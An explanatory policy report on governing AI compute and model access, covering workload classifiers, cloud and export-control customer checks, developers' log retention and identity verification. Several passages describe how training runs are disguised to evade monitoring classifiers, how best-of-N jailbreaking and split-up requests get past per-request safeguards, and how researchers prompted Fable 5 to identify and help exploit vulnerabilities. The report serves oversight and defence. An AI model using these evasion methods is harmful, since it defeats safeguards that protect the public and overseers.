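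The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. To test it on disguises, Rahman and Tajdari trained it on all but one type and tested it on the type they had left out. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% in these tests. It was least accurate, at 43 to 87%, on disguises they had designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version worked.

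The classifier judges 30 seconds of data at a time. If its 3% false-positive rate holds for each of those windows, a chip running only inference would cause about 88 false alarms a day. A provider would have to combine many windows before acting, and the accuracy of the combined result would depend on whether the errors were random or kept affecting the same innocent customer.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 with a probe clamped around its power cable, rather than using the chip's own counters. From five seconds of data, their classifier could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. They also disguised training runs in four ways, and tested each disguise on a classifier that had been given examples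 of only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the drop in power during the optimiser update raised that to at least 98%.

The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, depending on the method and the model. If that also held for large projects, a $100 million training run would cost roughly $140 million to $325 million. The disguise that worked best changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters, so it is better suited to adapting an existing model than to building a new one. These results are fairly encouraging for detecting the training of new frontier models, but less so for detecting dangerous modifications of existing ones.

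Neither study comes close to the scale of a frontier project. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips together, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several chips was harder to hide, with detection rates of at least 99.6%, because the traffic between chips gives extra clues. This seems likely to hold for 20,000 chips, but somebody needs to test it.

The counter readings also have to be trustworthy. A customer who rents a machine usually can't tamper with the provider's readings, but a company that runs its own data centre controls all the software and could feed an inspector false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need chips with tamper-resistant counters in that case. An inspector's own probe avoids the problem, but somebody has to install and guard it.

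Newer work relies more on what the customer declares. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the current flowing into a chip fits the job the customer says it is running. This method might work better against unfamiliar disguises, because it doesn't require earlier examples of them.

A more basic problem is that training and inference may become more alike. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that workload classification works only as long as the two leave different traces. Developers already train models by having them produce many answers and rewarding the good ones, so a growing part of training is itself inference.

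### What encryption hides

Even when a customer encrypts a job, the provider can still do compute accounting and at least a rough classification of the workload. Chips such as the H100 can run a job in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where the provider can't read the code or data. But the provider still knows how many chips the customer is renting and for how long, and can measure the chips' power draw and the traffic between machines.

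A provider can't find out which model is running inside an encrypted, sealed area or what data the customer trained it on. Providers don't normally look at those things anyway, so encryption mainly backs their promise not to look with a technical barrier. Heim and colleagues hope the sealed area could also help with verification. Through attestation, a customer could prove, for instance, that it had run a particular safety test without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

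### The US proposal of January 2024

The US Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a much broader scheme. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including those who only rented a small server for a website, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The department said one purpose of these records was to let law enforcement request them, so the proposal was at least as much about tracing hackers as about AI.

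Under the rule, a provider would have recorded each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, and means and source of payment, along with the IP addresses used to reach the account and the dates and times of access. An American company with a foreign beneficial owner would also have counted as a foreign customer. A provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone, so the rule would have affected American customers too, which is relevant to civil-liberties groups' objections.

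The AI part of the proposed rule would have required providers to report to the Department of Commerce when a foreign person used a provider or reseller to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* points out that this definition could cover every sufficiently large model, and that the department left the technical details for later. The duty would have applied when the provider knew about the training, so its value depended partly on how well providers could classify workloads.

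The government could also have ordered providers to refuse or restrict customers, but only in response to malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues noted that this limit left the government with no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later. American developers would have reported their own large training runs under the executive order, with no check by the provider. Egan and Heim had earlier suggested combining the two approaches, with light identity checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones above the compute threshold.

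The proposal was based on two executive orders, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explains. The identity checks came from an order that Trump signed in January 2021. The duties concerning resellers and AI training came from Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place. The department could in principle still have gone ahead with the identity checks, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule. Providers' current duties towards remote users come from the export rule of November 2026.

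California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was narrower. It would have covered operators of clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. If a customer rented enough compute to train a model large enough to fall under the bill, the operator would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's machines. These requirements would have applied to American customers as well as foreign ones, so the bill was closer to Egan and Heim's scheme than the federal proposal was.

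### Ways around the scheme

The most obvious way to avoid a threshold is to split the work among several providers. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much compute as the one before. If the threshold is just above what the largest current model used, a developer building the next one would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each. Few companies can supply that much compute, and training across that many sites would be slow and awkward.

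If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep a run of 10^27 below it at each one, but only three for a run of 2 × 10^26. A developer could also train a model partly at one provider and then continue at the next. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to watch how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. A customer whose cluster could reach the threshold in three months would then attract attention even if the customer left after three weeks.

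Providers could also compare their customer lists. Private set intersection lets two companies find the names that appear on both lists without revealing the others. Competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, so Egan and Heim asked for official guidance. They point out that US authorities have already accepted sharing information about cybersecurity threats. The comparison fails if the customer gives each provider a different name. Matching names also doesn't show what the customer did at each provider, so Rahman and Tajdari consider reliable workload classification a precondition for catching runs split between providers.

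Companies that own their chips are a bigger problem. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to their compute providers. Heim and colleagues say that such developers and providers have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both profit from faster progress. They suggest direct inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, licences for large compute providers and rules that keep providers more independent of their customers. All of these require the government to do work that an independent provider would otherwise do, and Egan and Heim concede that covering in-house compute would probably require new legal authority. Inspectors also have the least reason to trust chips' own counters when the company being inspected owns the chips.

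Customers can also go to a provider in another country. In 2023 Egan and Heim thought American companies had enough of the market for a purely American scheme to make a difference, but they expected it to drive some customers abroad over time. They propose persuading allies to adopt the same checks and, if that fails, threatening to withhold American chips from countries that refuse. They would also like an international body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that don't meet them.

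The threat only works while foreign providers depend on chips that the US and its allies control, and using it too freely would give those providers a reason to look for other suppliers. Allies may also object to American companies reporting on their citizens and businesses to the US government. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the customer's own country instead, and the two governments could agree on what to share.

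## What must sellers and data centres now know about remote users?

In November 2026 the US government began using foreign data centres' need for American-designed chips to find out who rents computing power from them. A new export rule requires a licence for chips that would give Chinese companies a lot of remote computing power, so anyone who ships chips to a foreign data centre without a licence has to know who the data centre's customers are.

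### How Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy

The gap dates back to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which followed the first chip controls of October 2022. According to National Law Review, the 2023 rule barred exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. But it didn't specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. The bureau's guidance on cloud computing suggested that it wasn't, because the guidance treated computing capacity as a service outside the export regulations.

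In its last week, the Biden administration tried to close the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on 15 January 2025. It controlled exports of advanced chips worldwide and of the learned parameters of some closed models. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes three groups of countries. The first needed no licences, the second could expect approval, and the third, which included China, could expect refusal. One aim of the rule was to limit China's access to computing power in offshore data centres.

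Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The replacement took another eighteen months. In the meantime, the government addressed remote access in at least one other rule, which appeared in the Federal Register in January 2026. One of its conditions for selling certain chips to China itself was that the buyer use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

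The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed its drafting. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing it. Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", but the term refers to the same chips.

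### What section 744.24 requires

The remote-access provisions are in new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. They apply to anyone who exports advanced AI chips or servers, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. That person needs a licence if they know the hardware is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for a restricted company. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing capacity, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips.

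The requirement applies worldwide, and WilmerHale notes that it has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. The usual licence exceptions aren't available either, and BIS decides each application case by case.

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore restricted even if all its staff and offices are in Singapore. A Singaporean company with large Chinese shareholders but no Chinese parent is a harder case. The licence requirement depends on headquarters, but BIS also expects checks on ownership and control, so that companies can't escape the rule through a spin-off or restructuring.

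The rule covers indirect access, so renting through a reseller doesn't avoid it. Katten and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) both interpret the rule as also covering customers that train models for a restricted company or provide models to one. That could include a Japanese AI developer with business customers in China. The relevant TPP seems hard to count in that case, since the same chips would be answering requests from Chinese and Japanese customers.

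The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centres" that share resources and balance workloads as a single system. A digital link is enough, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across linked sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest.

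Jones Day points out that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't ignore obvious signs and then plead ignorance.

A licence can also become necessary after delivery. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of a chip that sits lawfully in an overseas data centre and never moves, while a customer from a restricted country rents it remotely. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, so the operator would need a licence even if it had no part in importing the chip. A seller that ships without a licence generally has to warn the buyer that one may be needed later.

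Data centres that were already serving restricted companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". They must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, so their business depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

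### Checking the customer's customers

A note to section 744.24 sets out how a seller can show that it lacked knowledge. The seller must obtain enough information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

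Suppose a Taiwanese server company is about to ship 2,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to a data centre in Japan. One of the data centre's customers is a Singaporean start-up with a parent company in Beijing. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, so the outcome depends on what the server company learns:

- If the start-up will rent 900 chips, the server company needs a licence.
- If it will rent 700, the server company can ship without one, but it should keep the KYC information and must warn the data centre about later changes.
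- If the start-up will rent 700 and a Japanese software firm will use another 200 to train a model for the same parent company, the total is 900 and the server company probably needs a licence.
- If the data centre replies that its customer list is confidential, the server company has to resolve the doubt in some other way, apply for a licence or call off the sale.
- If the start-up expands from 700 chips to 900 a year after delivery, the data centre needs the licence.

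The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to identify their customers. Under the new rule, BIS can get information about a Japanese data centre's customers without regulating the data centre as a cloud provider, because the data centre needs the chips and so has a reason to answer the seller's questions.

The seller usually can't verify the answers, though. A data centre that wants the chips may leave out a customer who could jeopardise the sale, and the seller has little incentive to press for more once the paperwork looks complete. The presumption of knowledge works well against missing answers but does little about plausible lies. The best protection against lies is probably the operator's fear of losing access to future chips if BIS finds out.

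Honest operators may also have trouble answering a chip seller's questions about remote users. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to information about their customers' customers. Such an operator would have to renegotiate with a reseller before it could answer fully.

The information also goes out of date. National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether they could detect a change of use after delivery, rather than checking only at the time of sale. But a customer's growth from 700 chips to 900 would appear in the operator's rental records, which the seller doesn't normally see.

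### How much computing power the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 can perform about 494.75 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide up to 757 H100s to restricted companies without a licence.

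National Law Review worked out the equivalents for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This threshold is much lower than earlier ones. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described at the time as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can power about 7,100 chips, more than nine times the new threshold.

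A customer just below the threshold could still train a fairly large model, but slowly. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, so an H100 can perform at most 9.895 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 757 of them can perform 7.49 × 10^17. Suppose the customer wants to train a model with 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. At 40% utilisation, the training would take

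10^25 / (7.49 × 10^17 × 0.4) ≈ 3.34 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days.

The run would take about 454 days at the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed. It would take about 193 days if the customer could do all the work with 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 is twice as fast, and still reach 40% utilisation. A run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, would take more than ten years with 16-bit numbers.

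So the threshold is low enough to keep a single customer from training a frontier model in a reasonable time. It is less of an obstacle to running or adapting existing models, or to training smaller ones. Ansari's hypothetical developer, who needs only 10^24 operations to train a model, would finish in 39 days.

The threshold measures how much capacity a customer can access, not how many operations it performs over time. This makes it easier to check than Egan and Heim's threshold, because an operator only needs to know how many chips it is providing to each customer. But customers can rent just under the limit for as long as they like. It also isn't entirely clear which customers' chips should be added together. WilmerHale describe the total as the access that restricted companies receive, which suggests that two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold.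 But the rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity", which could mean that each customer is counted separately.

A customer could also rent 757 H100s from each of three unrelated data centres. If it could train one model across all three without losing speed, it would reach 10^25 operations in about 129 days. Connecting the sites this way might turn them into linked data centres, but each operator would see only the activity at its own site unless the operators compared customer records.

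### What the rule leaves out

Section 744.24 doesn't apply to chips in the United States. As National Law Review explains, nobody has exported those chips, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering this licence requirement, although other restrictions might apply to a particular customer. That seems odd for a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models. One argument for the distinction is that American authorities can demand records from a provider in Virginia much more easily than from one in Malaysia.

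Access below the threshold needs no licence under this section. But a seller has to ask about a data centre's customers to know whether it is below the threshold, so the KYC duty will probably produce records about some customers who never need a licence.

The third exclusion is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The computing power must be used only to rank, filter or suggest existing products, services or content, so a system that generates new content doesn't qualify. Anyone who relies on the exclusion has to report the arrangement to BIS.

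An operator could find it difficult to verify that a customer runs only a recommender system. Workload classifiers can often distinguish training from inference, but recommender systems involve both. Unless the customer agrees to closer inspection, the operator will mostly have to rely on the customer's own account of what the chips are doing.

### The claim that an older rule already applied

BIS also claims that much of this remote use already needed a licence. It reads a 2023 provision of section 744.23 as applying when a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it uses more than 50% of the total computing power. On this reading, chips for that data centre are "for" the restricted company, even if somebody else owns them.

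The two tests can give different answers, because one depends on the amount of computing power and the other on the customer's share of it. These examples assume a data centre with one restricted customer:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s the customer rents | Above 12,000,000 TPP? | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,200 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 800 | Yes | No |
| 600 | 400 | No | Yes |
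| 2,000 | 700 | No | No |

A small data centre can't rely on the new threshold alone. The one in the third example provides much less than 12,000,000 TPP but could still fall under the older section as BIS interprets it.

BIS says that companies that violated the older requirement should disclose it voluntarily. Data centres that built their business on Chinese customers may then be admitting to a violation that a court would not have recognised, but they could face harsher treatment if they stay silent, BIS finds out and its interpretation holds up in court.

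Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centres "contestable", and the case against them seems strong. The 2023 rule did not mention rented computing power, and the bureau's guidance had treated it as a service outside the regulations. National Law Review says the ban in effect applies retroactively. BIS calls the new section a "logical extension" of the existing controls, which reasonably describes its purpose but doesn't show that companies should have read the older rule that way.

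### Whether BIS has the authority

Lawyers also question whether BIS can impose all of the new requirements without a new law. Its powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale argues that the rule appears to extend those powers from chip exports to a service that non-American companies provide using those chips.

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this kind of authority. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it, but it had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

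The bureau's support for the bill weakens its legal position, since a critic can ask why it wanted Congress to grant a power it already had. The best answer is that the new rule formally controls hardware. Shipping a server is an actual export, so BIS can ask the seller what the server is for. This argument is much weaker for an operator that starts serving a new customer with chips it already owns, because only the user changes. A court could therefore uphold the seller's duties but reject some of the operator's. The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute and might also allow BIS to restrict foreigners' use of chips inside the United States.

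### Reactions by early December 2026

NVIDIA responded by halting server shipments to Southeast Asia and requiring foreign chip-rental companies to use its monitoring software. The software can help these companies show where their chips are, but they still need their own records to show who rents them.

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to submit formal comments, but they must comply in the meantime. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting mainly on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. A higher threshold would spare more operators the licensing process, but it would also let restricted customers train larger models.

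Other governments are also starting to ask for records. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures could help investigators check whether a data centre has as many chips as it claims, though they wouldn't identify its remote users. The US Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip export controls against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to ask data centres about customers as well.

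## What do AI developers record about their customers?

A data centre's rental records identify the company that rents the chips, but not that company's customers. If the company is an AI developer that sells access to its models, it keeps its own record of each request.

### What one request leaves behind

Suppose a software company in Leeds has built an assistant for solicitors on top of a developer's model. At 14:32 a solicitor asks the assistant to summarise a lease. The company's server adds some instructions of its own and sends everything to the developer through the API, along with its API key. The developer will typically record:

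| Item | In this example | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and account | The software company | Billing, and deciding which models it may use |
| API key and project | The key for the lease assistant | Accepting or refusing the request |
| Time | 14:32:07 | Usage limits and investigations |
| Network (IP) address | The company's server | Noticing stolen keys |
| Model and token counts | 9,000 tokens in, 600 out | Calculating the price |
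| Content | Instructions, question, lease and summary | Answering the request, then detecting abuse |
| Safety flags | Scores from automated classifiers | Blocking the request or sending it for review |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process and developers charge for.

The solicitor doesn't appear in this record, because the network address belongs to the company's server and only the company knows who logged in to its assistant. But the lease probably names a landlord and a tenant, who may not know that either company exists.

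Developers treat the content of requests differently from other customer data. OpenAI keeps the content of API requests, and the classifier results derived from it, in "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days by default. That limit doesn't cover account details, billing information or usage statistics, which OpenAI classes as "system data". Two months later, OpenAI could therefore probably still tell that the Leeds company had sent a 9,000-token request, but not that it was about a lease.

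There may be other copies. By default, one of OpenAI's main API services stores each answer for at least 30 days so the customer can retrieve it, and another keeps whole conversations until the customer deletes them. Customers can keep logs too. OpenAI lets businesses and universities on certain plans obtain logs and metadata from their ChatGPT workspaces. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, customers who build on its Gemini models can keep logs for 7 to 55 days, or copy them into datasets with no set time limit. A customer's log can be more useful for identifying a person than the developer's, because the customer usually knows which employee was logged in.

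### How long the content lasts

The periods in the next table come from the companies' own documents as of late 2026. These include Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API, and Google's separate rules for business customers of Google Cloud. The periods for Amazon Bedrock, which offers many companies' models through Amazon's cloud, come from AWS's *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

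| Service | Ordinary models | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | All content, up to 30 days | The same by default |
| Anthropic API | All content, up to 30 days; flagged content, up to 2 years | All content, at least 30 days (Claude Fable and Mythos) |
| Gemini API | All content, 55 days | No separate period |
| Google Cloud | Flagged prompts only, up to 90 days | All content, up to 30 days (Claude Fable and Mythos, OpenAI's recent GPT models) |
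| Amazon Bedrock | Nothing for Claude Opus 4.8; flagged content, up to 30 days, for most OpenAI models | All content, up to 30 days (Claude Fable) |

A longer retention period can cover less data. Google Cloud's 90 days apply only to prompts that a classifier flagged as suspicious, and customers who have negotiated a master agreement with Google are exempt by default. The 30 days for the most capable models apply to every prompt and response.

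Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years and the safety classifier's scores for up to seven. For the last five of those years, the company could see that a classifier had flagged a customer without being able to read the conversation to check whether the classifier was right. The same periods apply to consumers, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic keeps other consumer chats until the user deletes them, then removes them from its systems within 30 days. If the user has allowed training on the chats, Anthropic may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years.

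Some business customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, under which the developer doesn't store their content after answering the request. Both OpenAI and Anthropic require customers to get approval first, and both still keep some records. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results, while OpenAI keeps system data and images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI also makes ZDR customers responsible for their own users' compliance with its policies, but a customer that keeps no logs of its own will find it hard to tell which users broke them.

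OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR for particular customers and models after written notice. In one arrangement, OpenAI then stores the content in encrypted form, and no person may review it unless the law requires a review. In the other, which OpenAI can impose if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read content that classifiers have flagged.

### Longer retention for the most capable models

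Anthropic has gone furthest in restricting ZDR. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and is available only to approved partners. Anthropic classed both as "covered models", a category for models that could do more damage if misused. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, the latest being Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days on every platform that offers these models, and longer if they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it.

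Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this with attacks that are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1 in 200 chance of working and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of

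1 − (1 − 1/200)^500 ≈ 92%.

A classifier that evaluates each request separately would block almost all of the 500 requests but let through the one that matters. Anyone who saw all 500 together would immediately recognise the attack.

This example doesn't quite establish that Anthropic needs the content. If the classifier flagged most of the failed attempts, the flags alone would reveal the attack, and Anthropic keeps flags even under ZDR. The argument for needing the content is stronger when attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, since no single piece would raise a flag. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over multiple sessions and accounts. Finding it requires comparing the text of requests that looked innocent when they arrived.

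InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June, Amazon's customers who used Claude Fable 5 had to let Amazon send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which was not required for earlier Claude models. By November, Amazon had stopped sharing this text. It now keeps the text itself for up to 30 days and carries out any human review that Anthropic requires.

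Google's customers have less clarity about where their data goes. Google's documentation says they must agree to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software analyses the data there, but a customer with confidentiality duties would want written confirmation of that.

Many businesses in regulated industries objected to the 30-day rule. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's policy. The customer stores the content on its own infrastructure, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find a risk, the customer receives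 the full alert, but OpenAI learns only its category and severity. A customer who appeals can choose to show OpenAI the underlying content.

Anthropic has since announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of requests and sends any flags to the customer's staff, who decide what to do. The company planned to phase it in from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR, an arrangement for which Amazon's documentation gives an end date of 31 December 2026.

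These designs keep confidential text away from the AI developer while still allowing checks across many requests. They should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's API key, because the bank is the victim and wants to stop the thief. They are weaker if the people running the customer's business are behind the misuse, since they hold the evidence and receive the warning. OpenAI at least gets a signal it can act on, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how much Anthropic learns from a flag.

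### How developers check identity

Developers use several levels of identity check, and most customers go through only the lowest ones. Verifying an email address or phone number shows only that someone could receive a code there. A payment card is slightly stronger evidence of identity because the issuing bank has usually identified the cardholder, but the developer doesn't see the bank's records and the card may be stolen.

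The next level is a **verified organisation**. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves before they can use some of its advanced models through the API. Someone presents a government ID on the organisation's behalf, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. The check connects the account to a real person, but it doesn't search for the organisation's owners and controllers, which Egan and Heim proposed doing for large compute customers.

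The fourth level is a **government ID with a selfie**. Anthropic began introducing this check in April 2026, and a policy covering it took effect on 8 July. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Persona doesn't accept scans or digital IDs. The user may also have to take a live selfie.

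Persona holds the images. Anthropic can look at them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them. Anthropic sets the time limit for deleting them, but its help page doesn't give the limit. On the same page, Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who people are, but also allows Persona to use it to improve its fraud prevention.

Anthropic lists no exemptions on that page, but it asks for the ID check only when people use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. A business that builds a product on Claude may also have many users whom Persona never checks.

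**Vetted programmes** require applicants to say why they want access as well as who they are. They mainly exist to give legitimate specialists access that would be too risky to offer everyone. A security researcher looking for flaws in a hospital's software sends much the same requests as a criminal, so a model that refuses the criminal will often refuse the researcher too. Anthropic runs two such programmes for cybersecurity. Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work, and the Cyber Verification Program is for security professionals who use other Claude models.

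OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, but a company can apply for a whole team, so its employees apparently don't each have to verify theirs. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a special access programme for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence. The programme relaxes some of the limits on biology research that could be used for good or harm, but the model still refuses to help with weapons.

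Users in a vetted programme may have to accept more logging. On Google Cloud, for example, the rule that Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days covers use of recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models within the Cyber Verification Program, but not ordinary use of those models. Anthropic has checked the programme's users most carefully, but the extra logging makes sense because they have access to riskier capabilities.

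OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested something similar for users who often trigger the monitors. OpenAI can apply this restriction without knowing users' names, but a flagged user can presumably escape it by opening a new account if OpenAI doesn't recognise them.

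### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two models based on users' nationality, which none of these checks reliably establishes.

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

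Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The Persona checks had begun two months earlier, but they wouldn't have solved the problem. Only some users had gone through them, and those users could have shown a driving licence, which normally doesn't establish citizenship. For API customers such as the software company in Leeds, Anthropic would also have needed the nationality of every solicitor who used the assistant. After the directive, Greenberg Traurig advised both AI developers and their business customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

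In theory, Anthropic could have blocked everyone and then readmitted Americans as they showed their passports. It had described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If 100 million had applied and 1% of the checks had failed because of blurry photos or expired documents, the company would have had a million cases to resolve. Americans without a passport would have needed some other proof. Selected businesses were easier to deal with, and on 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.

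The government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found that they could prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that the letter gave no specific details. It also argued that thorough monitoring, which the 30-day retention rule made possible, would let it detect and stop successful attacks quickly.

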